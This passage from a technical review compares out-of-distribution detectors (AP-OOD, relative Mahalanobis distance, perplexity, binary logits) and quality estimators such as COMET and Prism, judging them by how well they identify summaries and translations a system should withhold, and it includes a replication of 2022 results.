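| RMD | 10,000 | 62.60 | 28.41 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 22.75 |
| Binary logits | 10,000 | 1.81 | 2.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
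| AP-OOD | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Without auxiliary data, AP-OOD cuts the share of CNN and Daily Mail articles wrongly accepted from 74.20% to 12.88%. On the far shifts, even MD detects nearly all of the texts, so there is little room for improvement. AP-OOD also beats RMD by a wide margin, although RMD uses 10,000 web documents.

Binary logits do better than AP-OOD if only the binary logits get web documents. This matters to developers because English web text is easy to obtain and logistic regression is simple. When both methods get the documents, AP-OOD has the lower mean error, but by less than one percentage point. AP-OOD's clearest advantage is for tasks where suitable auxiliary data is scarce, such as translation from a less widely spoken language.

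Hofmann and colleagues call training without auxiliary texts "unsupervised", but they still used auxiliary texts to choose the hyperparameters. They trained versions with different values of β and different numbers of heads, then kept the one that best separated in-domain texts from a validation set of auxiliary texts, which for the summarizer were web documents from C4. A developer without auxiliary texts could not choose hyperparameters this way.

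The choice of β has a large effect on near shifts. In a separate comparison on summarization inputs, the FPR95 on CNN/Daily Mail was 11.07% with β set to 0.25 and 63.31% with β set to 2. But even the worst value of β in the search gave a mean FPR95 of 25.42%, lower than Deep SVDD's 27.84%. The choice of β therefore accounts for some of the improvement on inputs, but probably not all of it.

The gains are much smaller in translation. Among earlier methods without auxiliary data, perplexity did best, with a mean FPR95 of 77.08%. AP-OOD lowered this to 70.37% using output embeddings, but at the threshold used for FPR95, it would still accept most of the unfamiliar sentences. Excluding the law set, which resembles the training data, only lowers AP-OOD's mean to about 68%. On the Koran, the average entropy of the next-token distributions did better than AP-OOD, with an FPR95 of 55.03% against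 80.45%.

Auxiliary data helps more than the new pooling does here. With 100,000 auxiliary sentence pairs, binary logits on input embeddings had a mean FPR95 of 55.29% and RMD had 59.10%, both better than AP-OOD without auxiliary data. AP-OOD trained on the same pairs reached 49.40%.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They scored the input representations without generating any output. The unfamiliar texts were 4chan posts, company annual reports, articles about long COVID, clinical records and tweets. AP-OOD's mean AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for MD. But its mean FPR95 was 55.81%, not much better than perplexity's 59.25%. On the 4chan posts, it had an AUROC of 0.88 but accepted 88% of the posts. The test shows that the method works with a decoder-only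 model, but results from one this small are weak evidence about current large models.

AP-OOD is slower than MD but much faster than generating a summary. For a batch of 32 articles of 512 tokens each, MD took 0.52 milliseconds and AP-OOD took 6.58. The summarizer's encoder took 28.43 milliseconds, and generating the summaries took about 35 seconds. A system that scores inputs can reject an article before generating its summary, while one that scores outputs has to generate the summary first.

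The attention weights don't easily explain a high score. Hofmann and colleagues examined a few summaries by hand and found it hard to trace the score to particular tokens. Their cautions about auxiliary data and untested kinds of input apply to both AP-OOD and the older methods.

### Do the 2022 figures hold up?

Hofmann and colleagues reran most of Ren and colleagues' methods to evaluate AP-OOD, which makes their paper a partial replication. They left out the retracted ForumSum dataset and give no reason for the retraction. Its omission changes little, because the other two far-shift datasets gave almost the same results for RMD and binary logits, and the human raters did not assess any ForumSum summaries.

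The table compares AUROCs from the two papers, chosen to show where they agree and where they don't.

| Task | Score | Test set | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Input RMD | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.828 | 0.814 |
| Summarization | Output RMD | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.958 | 0.934 |
| Summarization | Input binary logits | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Summarization | Perplexity | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.417 |
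| Summarization | Output MD | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.944 | 0.627 |
| Summarization | Input nearest neighbour | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.887 | 0.543 |
| Translation | Input binary logits | Subtitles | 0.950 | 0.916 |
| Translation | Input RMD | Medical | 0.840 | 0.672 |
| Translation | Perplexity | Medical | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Translation | Perplexity | IT | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Translation | Perplexity | Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |

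The main summarization results hold up well. RMD and binary logits each had nearly the same AUROCs in both papers, and perplexity again did worse than chance on CNN/Daily Mail. In translation, binary logits also gave similar results on most test sets, though RMD was clearly worse on medical text.

The result for plain MD on summaries did not replicate. In 2022 it separated CNN and Daily Mail summaries from BBC ones almost as well as RMD did, but in 2026 it was only slightly better than chance. One known difference is the data used to fit the Gaussian. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 reference summaries written by people, whereas Hofmann and colleagues appear to have used 100,000 summaries written by the model. It is unclear why that would make detection worse, since a Gaussian fitted to machine-written summaries should be closer to the machine-written BBC summaries in the test.

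The summarizers or their generation settings may also have differed. Perplexity's AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail was almost the same in both papers, but on Newsroom it fell from 0.665 to 0.529. Whatever the cause, it had much less effect on RMD, perhaps because it mostly added variation that also appears in the background texts and that the subtraction therefore cancels.

The nearest-neighbour score fell even further on CNN/Daily Mail inputs. In 2022 it had surprisingly beaten RMD on these articles, but it did not do so again. Ren and colleagues used the distance to the 1,000th-nearest neighbour, which depends on how many training examples the system stores, so storing a different number or choosing a different neighbour could change the result.

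The results differ most for perplexity in translation, where its score on IT text and subtitles rose from well below chance to above 0.91. A reversed sign can't account for this, since it would only turn 0.343 into 0.657. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity works well in translation because the source sentence leaves few acceptable outputs. That could explain why it did better on translation than on summarization in their tests, but not why it did better than in 2022, when the task was also English-to-French translation.

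Perplexity had a higher AUROC in 2026 than in 2022 on all eight shared test sets. A different set of in-domain test sentences could have raised all eight together. But IT text went from the lowest AUROC of the eight to the highest, which suggests that the models also assigned different probabilities to the unfamiliar sentences.

Training length is a plausible cause. The 2022 model was trained for two million steps and the 2026 model for 100,000, both with a batch size of 1,024. Twenty times as much training could make a model more confident in general, including when it copies technical terms or completes stock phrases in unfamiliar text. The groups also used different optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters. Ren and colleagues generated translations with a beam search that tracked ten candidates at a time. Hofmann and colleagues don't give the beam size in their description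 of the translation set-up.

But training length can't explain every such difference. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained both their translation models for 100,000 steps from the same starting model. On French input, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.37 with the English-German model and 0.87 with the English-Russian one. So perplexity can be a good detector with one model and a bad one with another, even when the training procedure is the same.

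A direct test would be to save one translation model at several points between 100,000 and two million training steps and measure perplexity's AUROC at each, keeping the test sentences and generation settings fixed. Neither paper reports this test, though Hofmann and colleagues have published their code, which should make the test easier to run. Until someone runs it, the 2022 translation figures are weak evidence that perplexity fails in translation generally, and the 2026 figures are weak evidence that it works.

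## Does unfamiliar input mean poor output?

A detector's AUROC can overstate or understate how well it identifies outputs to withhold. The clearest example in Ren and colleagues' tests is a set of legal translations.

### The law dataset

The benchmark counts the law sentences as OOD, but no score detected them. Input RMD had an AUROC of 0.389, so in 61% of pairs it rated a held-out WMT15 sentence as less familiar than a law sentence. The model translated the law sentences better than any other test set, with a BLEURT score of 0.781 against 0.674 on the held-out sentences. BLEU was also higher, at 53.8 against 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100.

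Ren and colleagues' figures for overlap with the training data, broken down here by phrase length, help explain why.

| Test set | Single words | Two words | Three words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT15 held-out data | 45.4% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Law | 48.8% | 16.1% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Medical | 33.5% | 10.7% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| MTNT | 31.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Law text shares more single words with the training data than the held-out sentences do, and nearly as many longer phrases. The detector failed by the benchmark's labels, but its result was correct for a developer who wants to withhold bad translations.

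Overlap explains only why law looks familiar. The background distance probably explains why it looks more familiar than the held-out data. Plain input MD scored 0.511 on law, so law sentences lie about as far from the training mean as held-out sentences do. Subtracting the background distance pushed the AUROC well below 0.5, which means law sentences must lie further from general web text than held-out sentences do.

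The opposite mistake also occurs. Input RMD detected newstest2014 as out-of-distribution fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.798, but the translations scored higher on BLEURT (0.731) than those of the held-out data and only slightly lower on BLEU (39.8). A system that rejected those sentences would discard translations about as good as its in-domain ones.

### What a filter removes

Darrin and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by using detectors as filters on their translation models. They set each detector's threshold to reject about 20% of in-domain inputs, then computed the average BLEU of the remaining translations, from familiar and unfamiliar inputs together.

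| Shift | Filter | Unfamiliar inputs removed | BLEU without filter | BLEU with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject area | MD | 62.7% | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| Subject area | Token probability | 24.2% | 46.2 | 50.9 |
| Related language | MD | 60.1% | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| Related language | Token probability | 64.6% | 50.1 | 59.7 |

When the subject changed, MD removed most of the unfamiliar inputs and average quality fell slightly. The models had translated those inputs almost as well as familiar ones (BLEU of 43.3 against 46.9), so there was little to gain by removing them. When the language changed, BLEU was only 18.3 on unfamiliar inputs against 60.5 on familiar ones, so almost any filter that caught the unfamiliar inputs would have raised average quality.

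Token probability removed far fewer inputs from other subject areas but raised quality more, because it removed worse translations. Darrin and colleagues had fine-tuned the translation model further for this baseline, which may have helped it. The version of their own detector that compares an output with the closest training distribution removed 63.1% of the inputs from other subject areas, but it discarded the better translations, so the average BLEU of those it kept fell from 43.3 to 37.4.

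### How closely do the scores track quality?

Ren and colleagues measured the link between a score and output quality with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items. Take every pair of outputs, and let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. For n outputs,

τ = (C − D) / ( n(n − 1)/2 ).

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose four summaries have ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 2 and perplexities of 1.5, 2.0, 1.8 and 3.0. Lower perplexity should go with a higher rating, and it does in five of the six pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Ren and colleagues reverse the sign of perplexity and OOD scores, so a positive τ always means the score works as intended. Ratings on a five-point scale often tie, and common variants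 of the formula adjust for this.

For whole datasets, unfamiliarity predicts output quality well. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine OOD translation sets, the set with the higher input RMD AUROC has the lower average BLEURT, which gives a τ of 0.72. The link is far weaker for individual outputs. The next table shows τ between each score and the human ratings of summaries.

| Score | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All four pooled |
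|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input MD | 0.044 | −0.018 | −0.017 | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Input binary logits | −0.022 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.233 |
| Output MD | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output binary logits | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |

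Perplexity is a modest guide to quality on BBC articles and close to useless on chat dialogues. Ignoring ties, it orders 63% of pairs correctly on BBC articles (τ = 0.256) and 53% on chat dialogues (τ = 0.068).

These figures come from only 100 rated summaries per dataset. With that many, τ for two unrelated rankings would fall between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95% of cases. Perplexity's results on Reddit TIFU and SAMSum are therefore indistinguishable from zero, and its fall from 0.256 to 0.068 is only about two standard errors. The fall is more believable because Ren and colleagues also found that the link between perplexity and ROUGE-1, an automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary, weakened steadily as the OOD score rose.

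In translation, perplexity remains a better guide to quality. Its τ with BLEURT is 0.309 on the held-out sentences and falls to between 0.222 and 0.227 on medical text, the Koran, IT and subtitles. But it rises to 0.389 on law and 0.341 on the noisy Reddit comments in MTNT, so unfamiliar input doesn't always make perplexity less informative.

### Ranking datasets or ranking outputs?

Within any single dataset, input RMD's τ is at most 0.133, and within XSum it is 0.015. When Ren and colleagues pool all the summaries, τ rises to 0.336, which is better than perplexity's.

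The jump occurs because pooling adds pairs of summaries from different datasets. Four sets of 100 summaries make 79,800 pairs, and 60,000 of these cross datasets. Raters scored the summaries of BBC articles far higher than those of chat dialogues, so a score that only distinguished the datasets would order many of those pairs correctly. Input RMD mostly ranks datasets rather than individual summaries. Its average τ within a dataset is about 0.03, so its overall τ of 0.336 implies a τ of roughly 0.44 on the pairs that cross datasets, ignoring ties.

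Whether that is useful depends on what users send. A service that receives news and chat logs in equal numbers can raise its average quality by withholding the chat summaries. If nearly all the input is BBC-style news, input RMD barely helps find the bad summaries. Ren and colleagues chose to test on a mixture of four equal parts, and a different mixture would change the pooled figure.

Output RMD does better within the shifted datasets, with a τ of 0.214 on Reddit TIFU and 0.314 on SAMSum, where perplexity does worst. This fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that bad summaries look unlike the reference summaries. The advantage does not extend to translation, where output RMD's τ within a dataset lies between −0.077 and 0.135, and input RMD's ranges from −0.071 on the Koran to 0.197 on law.

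The table also shows that a better detector can be worse at predicting quality. Input binary logits detected CNN and Daily Mail articles far better than plain input MD did, but had a lower pooled τ (0.233 against 0.328). Binary logits give near and far shifts similar scores, although the near-shift summaries are much better.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports a similar division in classifiers for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A detector built on a generative model separated familiar from unfamiliar recordings extremely well but was little help in predicting which familiar ones the classifier would get right. The maximum softmax probability was poor at separating the recordings but good at predicting correct classifications, except at its very highest values, where it was misleading.

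*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores, including some based on Mahalanobis distance, on three chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The link between high scores and unsupported statements was often weak and varied widely by task and model.

### Does perplexity measure ambiguity, and distance missing data?

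Ren and colleagues argue that perplexity and distance might complement each other because perplexity reflects ambiguity in the task, while distance reflects a lack of relevant training. Malinin and Gales call these data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, also known as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A summary can go wrong for either reason, so a system should check both scores.

Some of the summarization results fit this explanation. Perplexity works best on BBC articles, where training data is plentiful, and output RMD works best on chat dialogues, where training data is missing. The translation results fit less well. If distance measured missing data, the Koran verses furthest from the training data should have had the worst translations, but the correlation between distance and poor translation was slightly negative for both input and output RMD.

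*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests the claim about perplexity more directly, using 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another has several, and the third omits so much context that the model should ask what the user means. Five language models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, answered the questions. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if a score ranks answers in the best possible order for rejection and 0 if it does no better than random rejection.

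Perplexity's ratio was 0.556 on the questions with one right answer. The only source of uncertainty in those questions is whether the model has learned the answer, so perplexity must also reflect missing knowledge. The ratio fell to 0.372 when several answers were acceptable. Having several good options raised the uncertainty scores, as Ren and colleagues' account predicts, but made them worse at finding errors, because a model can spread its probability over several correct answers. The ratio was 0.415 when the vague questions were mixed with the single-answer ones. Vagueness lowered the uncertainty scores when it should have raised them, and the models often answered confidently.

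Distance doesn't match epistemic uncertainty exactly either. Li and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty about which model parameters are right. It shrinks towards zero as in-domain data accumulates, but out-of-domain inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In their experiment with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a detector that accounted for this uncertainty got worse as the training set grew, until it was nearly the same as an ordinary classifier.

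The division isn't clean, but there is still a practical case for using both scores as long as they make different mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports one supporting result from outside language. On a tabular dataset, rejecting predictions by total uncertainty worked better than using the aleatoric or epistemic part alone.

### Two ways to combine the scores

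Perplexity and RMD are on different scales, so adding the raw numbers would let one of them dominate. Ren and colleagues' simpler solution is to replace each score with its percentile rank. If an output's score ranks R-th from the bottom among N outputs, its percentile rank is 100 × R/N, and the combined score is

percentile rank of perplexity + percentile rank of RMD.

Suppose a copyright notice has a perplexity rank of 20 and an RMD rank of 95, while a good, detailed summary of a BBC article has ranks of 70 and 10. A system using perplexity alone would withhold the summary first. Adding the two ranks gives the notice 115 and the summary 80, so the system would withhold the notice first instead. In the real data, the two copyright notices described at the start were among the three CNN and Daily Mail summaries with the worst combined scores.

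The other method is a linear regression,

predicted quality = b₀ + b₁ × perplexity + b₂ × input RMD + b₃ × output RMD.

Ren and colleagues chose the weights using a random 10% of the data, measuring quality with ROUGE-1 for summaries and BLEURT for translations. They then compared the predictions for summaries with the human ratings, which the regression had not used.

| Score | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Summaries, pooled | Translations, pooled |
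|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 | 0.286 |
| Rank sum with input RMD | 0.186 | 0.134 | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.358 | 0.361 |
| Rank sum with output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 | 0.356 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 | 0.352 |

On the pooled summaries, τ rises from 0.300 with perplexity to 0.415 with the rank sum and 0.422 with the regression. With 400 summaries, the gain over perplexity is large enough to matter, but the difference between the two methods is too small to be meaningful.

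Much of that gain again comes from telling datasets apart. Within XSum, neither combination beats perplexity, and within SAMSum, both do worse than output RMD alone. In translation, adding input RMD to perplexity lowers τ from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran and from 0.225 to 0.154 on IT text. The exception is CNN/Daily Mail, where the rank sum reaches 0.350 although neither score alone exceeds 0.19. The two scores must therefore be detecting different bad summaries.

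Each method needs something that a developer may not have. The rank sum needs a reference pool of earlier scores, because a percentile rank is meaningless for a single output. The pool needs no quality labels, but its contents affect the ranks. If it held only BBC articles, nearly every chat dialogue would get an RMD rank close to 100, and the system could no longer distinguish slightly odd inputs from very odd ones. Ren and colleagues ranked each output among the test data, which included every kind of shift they studied.

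The regression can score one output at a time, but it needs quality labels on shifted data. The random 10% it was trained on appears to have come from the same mixture as the test data, so it included examples of each shift. A regression trained only on BBC articles would presumably give distance little weight, because distance and quality are almost unrelated in those articles.

### Learning from one shift to handle another

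A developer can rarely collect labels for a shift before it happens, but labels from a different shift may help. Kamath, Jia and Liang tested this idea in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), using a model that answered questions by copying a phrase from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other question collections.

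The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, between 40% and 48% in four of the other five collections, and 18% in the fifth. Refusing every unfamiliar question would therefore throw away many correct answers. But trusting the model's confidence would let through too many wrong ones, because the same confidence went with lower accuracy outside SQuAD. Answers given a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere.

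Kamath and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the first model's answer is correct. The calibrator is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that uses seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. Its training data included 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one unfamiliar collection. The researchers used a different unfamiliar collection in the test and averaged the results over all 20 such pairings.

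| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% |
| Highest probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% |
| Perfect ordering of the model's answers | 74.9% |

The outlier detector is the most informative comparison because it differed from the best calibrator only in its labels. It had the same design, seven inputs and mixture of training data, but it learned to predict whether a question came from SQuAD instead of whether the answer was right. That change cut the share of questions answered from 56.1% to 37.9%, which is strong evidence that detecting unfamiliar input and predicting errors are different tasks.

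Signs of unfamiliarity still helped when the calibrator could weigh them against confidence. Removing passage length, which varies a lot between the collections, lowered the share of questions answered to 51.7%, and removing all the probabilities lowered it to 24.6%. The calibrator also improved most when its unfamiliar training questions resembled those in the test. Two collections used snippets from the web, and training on either one helped with the other. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

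When Kamath and colleagues varied the mix of questions, the calibrator's advantage nearly vanished if all or none of the questions came from SQuAD. The highest probability ranks answers reasonably well within one kind of data, but it becomes less reliable when a system applies one threshold to several kinds. This is consistent with the gap between the within-dataset and pooled results for summaries.

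Later work on classification extended the rank sum. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) combined epistemic and aleatoric scores and outperformed earlier methods at detecting toxic comments, a task where people often disagree about the label. Such scores mix the two ranks with a weight α between 0 and 1, and equal weights give the same order as Ren and colleagues' sum. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) applied them to medical texts and chose α using validation data, which again requires labels. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) still includes a rank-based mixture among the methods it compares.

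However, success in classification may not transfer to generation. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* notes that distance-based scores had been useful for selective classification, but their reported results for generated text were notably poor.

### Are these methods answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues would object to combining distances and probabilities, because they argue that neither measures whether an input came from another distribution. They tested a method close to Ren and colleagues' on image classifiers, adding normalised MD to maximum softmax probability. It improved detection for some models on one dataset but gave no clear advantage on two others.

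They also estimated how much error would remain with any distance measure. They trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would never have. Even with features from the largest vision model they tested, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of new categories. Part of the remaining error came from irrelevant directions in the features. Keeping only the most useful directions raised MD's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. RMD improved detection little or not at all with the Transformer-based image models, although its subtraction is meant to cancel irrelevant directions.

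Part of the objection applies less to Ren and colleagues' version of RMD. Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and that an input's probability under the training distribution gives no information about this ratio by itself. RMD and binary logits do estimate such a ratio, using general web text to represent OOD text. But Li and colleagues also argue that a class for "anything else" works only if its examples resemble what users later send, and that criticism applies to both methods.

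The better reply is that a system deciding whether to abstain has to rank good outputs above bad ones, and doesn't have to identify where an input came from. Li and colleagues judged their combined score by detection, whereas Ren and colleagues judged theirs by output quality, so the sum can fail the first test and pass the second. For law, correctly identifying where the input came from would have led to a worse decision.

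This reply makes output quality the only fair test, and distance predicts quality much less well than it detects unfamiliar input. Input RMD can distinguish a chat log from a news article but is almost no help in identifying which chat summaries are acceptable. Output RMD does better, but the evidence for individual outputs comes mainly from 200 rated summaries from two datasets. Models built specifically to judge output quality are an obvious alternative.

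Li and colleagues also advise developers to decide whether they want a model to flag a shift or handle it. Kamath and colleagues' results suggest when each approach is better. With 2,000 examples from an unfamiliar collection other than the one used in the test, training the calibrator on them let the question-answering model answer 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy, while adding them to the model's training data let it answer 51.8%. When the examples came from the same collection as the test questions, retraining the model worked better. A publisher who knows that CNN articles are coming should probably fine-tune the summarizer on some of them and keep the calibrator for unexpected inputs.

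## What other signals of output quality can decide when to abstain?

A person would judge a summary or a translation by checking it against its source, which neither RMD nor perplexity does directly. Ren and colleagues compared their scores with three outside models that make this check.

### Entailment scores for summaries

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. To judge a summary, a separate model takes the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis:

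NLI score = p(document implies summary).

If an article reports that police pulled a man from a creek, "A man was in the water" should score high and "A man drowned" should score low. The score measures only factual consistency, so a useless summary that repeats one trivial sentence from the article would still score very well.

The NLI score is a poor OOD detector, but this is not a flaw because it is meant to measure output quality. Its AUROC for OOD detection was 0.440 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.469 on Newsroom, and its highest was 0.743 on SAMSum.

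It predicts human ratings much better. Kendall's τ was 0.337 on XSum, 0.308 on CNN/Daily Mail, 0.226 on Reddit TIFU and 0.132 on SAMSum, higher than perplexity's on all four. On the pooled summaries it was 0.381, close to output RMD (0.385) and below the rank sum of perplexity and output RMD (0.415). With only 400 rated summaries, the gap between 0.381 and 0.415 is too small to tell which is better.

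The decline from XSum to SAMSum suggests that the NLI model may also be less reliable on unfamiliar text. NLI training data consists largely of plain declarative sentences, so a chat dialogue is an unusual premise. Output RMD was most useful on SAMSum, where it reached 0.314 and entailment was least useful. Ren and colleagues didn't report a score that combines RMD with entailment. All their combined scores include perplexity instead.

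### Scoring translations without a reference

Quality estimation for translation scores a translation using only the source sentence, without a human reference. Ren and colleagues tested two such scores. COMET fine-tunes XLM-R, a large multilingual language model, to reproduce human ratings of translations. Prism, which needs no ratings, is the perplexity of the translation under a second translation model, trained on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. A model with different training may assign low probability to a stock phrase that the model producing the translation rates as highly probable.

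COMET and Prism were weak OOD detectors, with AUROCs between 0.435 and 0.724. On the pooled translations, Kendall's τ with BLEURT was 0.336 for COMET and 0.301 for Prism, compared with 0.286 for perplexity and 0.361 for the rank sum of perplexity and input RMD.

COMET had a higher τ than the rank sum within eight of the ten test sets, although the rank sum did better on the pooled data. COMET scored 0.359 against 0.161 on the Koran, and 0.414 against 0.354 on the Reddit comments in MTNT. The rank sum scored higher on law and on the held-out WMT15 sentences. Its pooled advantage therefore comes mostly from telling datasets apart. A service that translates one kind of text would probably do better with COMET, while the rank sum might suit one that receives a wide mixture.

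Ren and colleagues say their own scores take much less compute than the outside models. The large version of XLM-R has about 550 million parameters, several times as many as the translation model it would be checking.

BLEURT, like COMET, is a model fine-tuned on human ratings of translations. It may share some of COMET's mistakes, which would make COMET look better in the comparison than it is. BLEURT may also be unreliable on unfamiliar text.

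### Do quality estimators work in new domains?

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this on biomedical abstracts. Most human ratings of translations come from the WMT competitions, which use the same domains, such as news, every year. The researchers had linguists with medical experience mark the errors in about 25,000 translated segments in 11 language pairs. They computed τ between each automatic score and the human judgements.

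| Score | Needs a reference | WMT | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| BLEURT | yes | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| COMET, best version on WMT | yes | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| COMET-QE | no | 0.294 | 0.205 |
| Prism, source version | no | 0.121 | 0.267 |

Raw correlations are hard to compare across test sets because they also depend on how much the translations vary in quality. Zouhar and colleagues therefore subtracted the average correlation of three simple word- and character-matching scores, which have no training domain, from each score's correlation. COMET-QE, the version of COMET that doesn't use a reference, was 0.152 above that average on WMT but only 0.037 above it on biomedical text. Prism was slightly below the average on WMT and 0.099 above it on biomedical text.

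They still call COMET the best biomedical metric in absolute terms, but they mean the version that uses a reference translation, which a system deciding whether to abstain doesn't have. Prism was the best of the tested scores that such a system could use.

Training the reference-based COMET on 1,000 in-domain biomedical judgements raised its τ from 0.287 to 0.313, and training it on 6,000 raised it to 0.328. The study covers one new domain, so the size of the drop could be different in others.

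BLEURT's result also weakens some of the evidence from Ren and colleagues, who used BLEURT to measure translation quality on unfamiliar text. If it ranks translations as poorly there as it did on these abstracts, the τ values for every score are quite noisy. Averages over whole datasets should be more reliable, and the BLEU results broadly match them.

Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, used the same biomedical data to test an estimator that needs no ratings. They start from a flaw in softmax probabilities, which must sum to one. If a German sentence translates equally well as "I will begin" or "I will start", the two verbs must share the probability, and a good choice may get only 0.5.

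Their remedy is a second output layer on the finished model. It turns each token's raw score z into a separate probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so both verbs can get 0.9. For each reference token y* in the training data, the layer learns by minimising

−log p(y*) − Σᵥ log(1 − p(v)),

where the sum runs over ten sampled "wrong" tokens v. The sampling leaves out tokens to which the original model gives a dominant share of the probability, because those are likely to be valid alternatives. An output's quality score is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

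Dinh and Niehues added the layer to Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and scored other systems' translations. The table gives Pearson correlations with human judgements, averaged over language pairs. COMETKiwi is a later COMET model that needs no reference translation.

| Score | WMT 2024 | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.058 | 0.098 |
| Sigmoid Head | 0.217 | 0.325 |
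| COMETKiwi | 0.377 | 0.197 |

COMETKiwi was clearly better on the kind of text it was trained on and clearly worse on biomedical text. The two studies share a dataset, so they are not independent evidence that the problem extends beyond medicine. Both point to the same cause, since the scores that remained reliable were trained on translations rather than ratings.

Newer estimators rely on the same ratings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google Translate's estimator, a version of the language model Gemma 3 fine-tuned on public WMT data.

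*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic raters, including COMETKiwi, on deliberately difficult texts. Its segment-level score measures how often a rater's comparison of two translations of the same source agrees with people's. Averaged over 14 language pairs, COMETKiwi scored 0.484, below the 0.494 of a baseline that receives only the translation, without the source. A version of MetricX-25 that uses no reference reached 0.524, and GEMBA-v2, which prompts GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.533. GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt was among the best at ranking whole translation systems (0.849) but scored only 0.489 on segments. These raters date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

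To decide what to withhold, a system has to rank translations of different sentences, but Lavie and colleagues compared different translations of the same sentence, which are often similar in quality. They also found that raters can give high scores to fluent text that is irrelevant to the source. This is more worrying for abstention, because the copyright notices and medicine-leaflet phrases that Wang and Sennrich's model produced were fluent but irrelevant.

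### Do translation systems use these scores to withhold text?

Recent work mostly describes responses to a low quality score other than abstaining. According to *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026), common uses of these scores are sending doubtful segments to human reviewers and choosing clean training data. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) filters sentence pairs this way, with a separate threshold for each language direction.

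*Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) comes closest to abstention. When a translation's estimated quality is too low, the system generates several more and picks one. Picking with the quality estimator gave worse results on every metric than a vote among the candidates, which in effect chooses the one most like the others. The estimator was better at separating clearly good translations from clearly bad ones than at ranking similar ones. Abstention mostly requires the first skill, so quality estimators may suit it better than their segment-level scores suggest.

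### Can different training make the model's confidence more useful?

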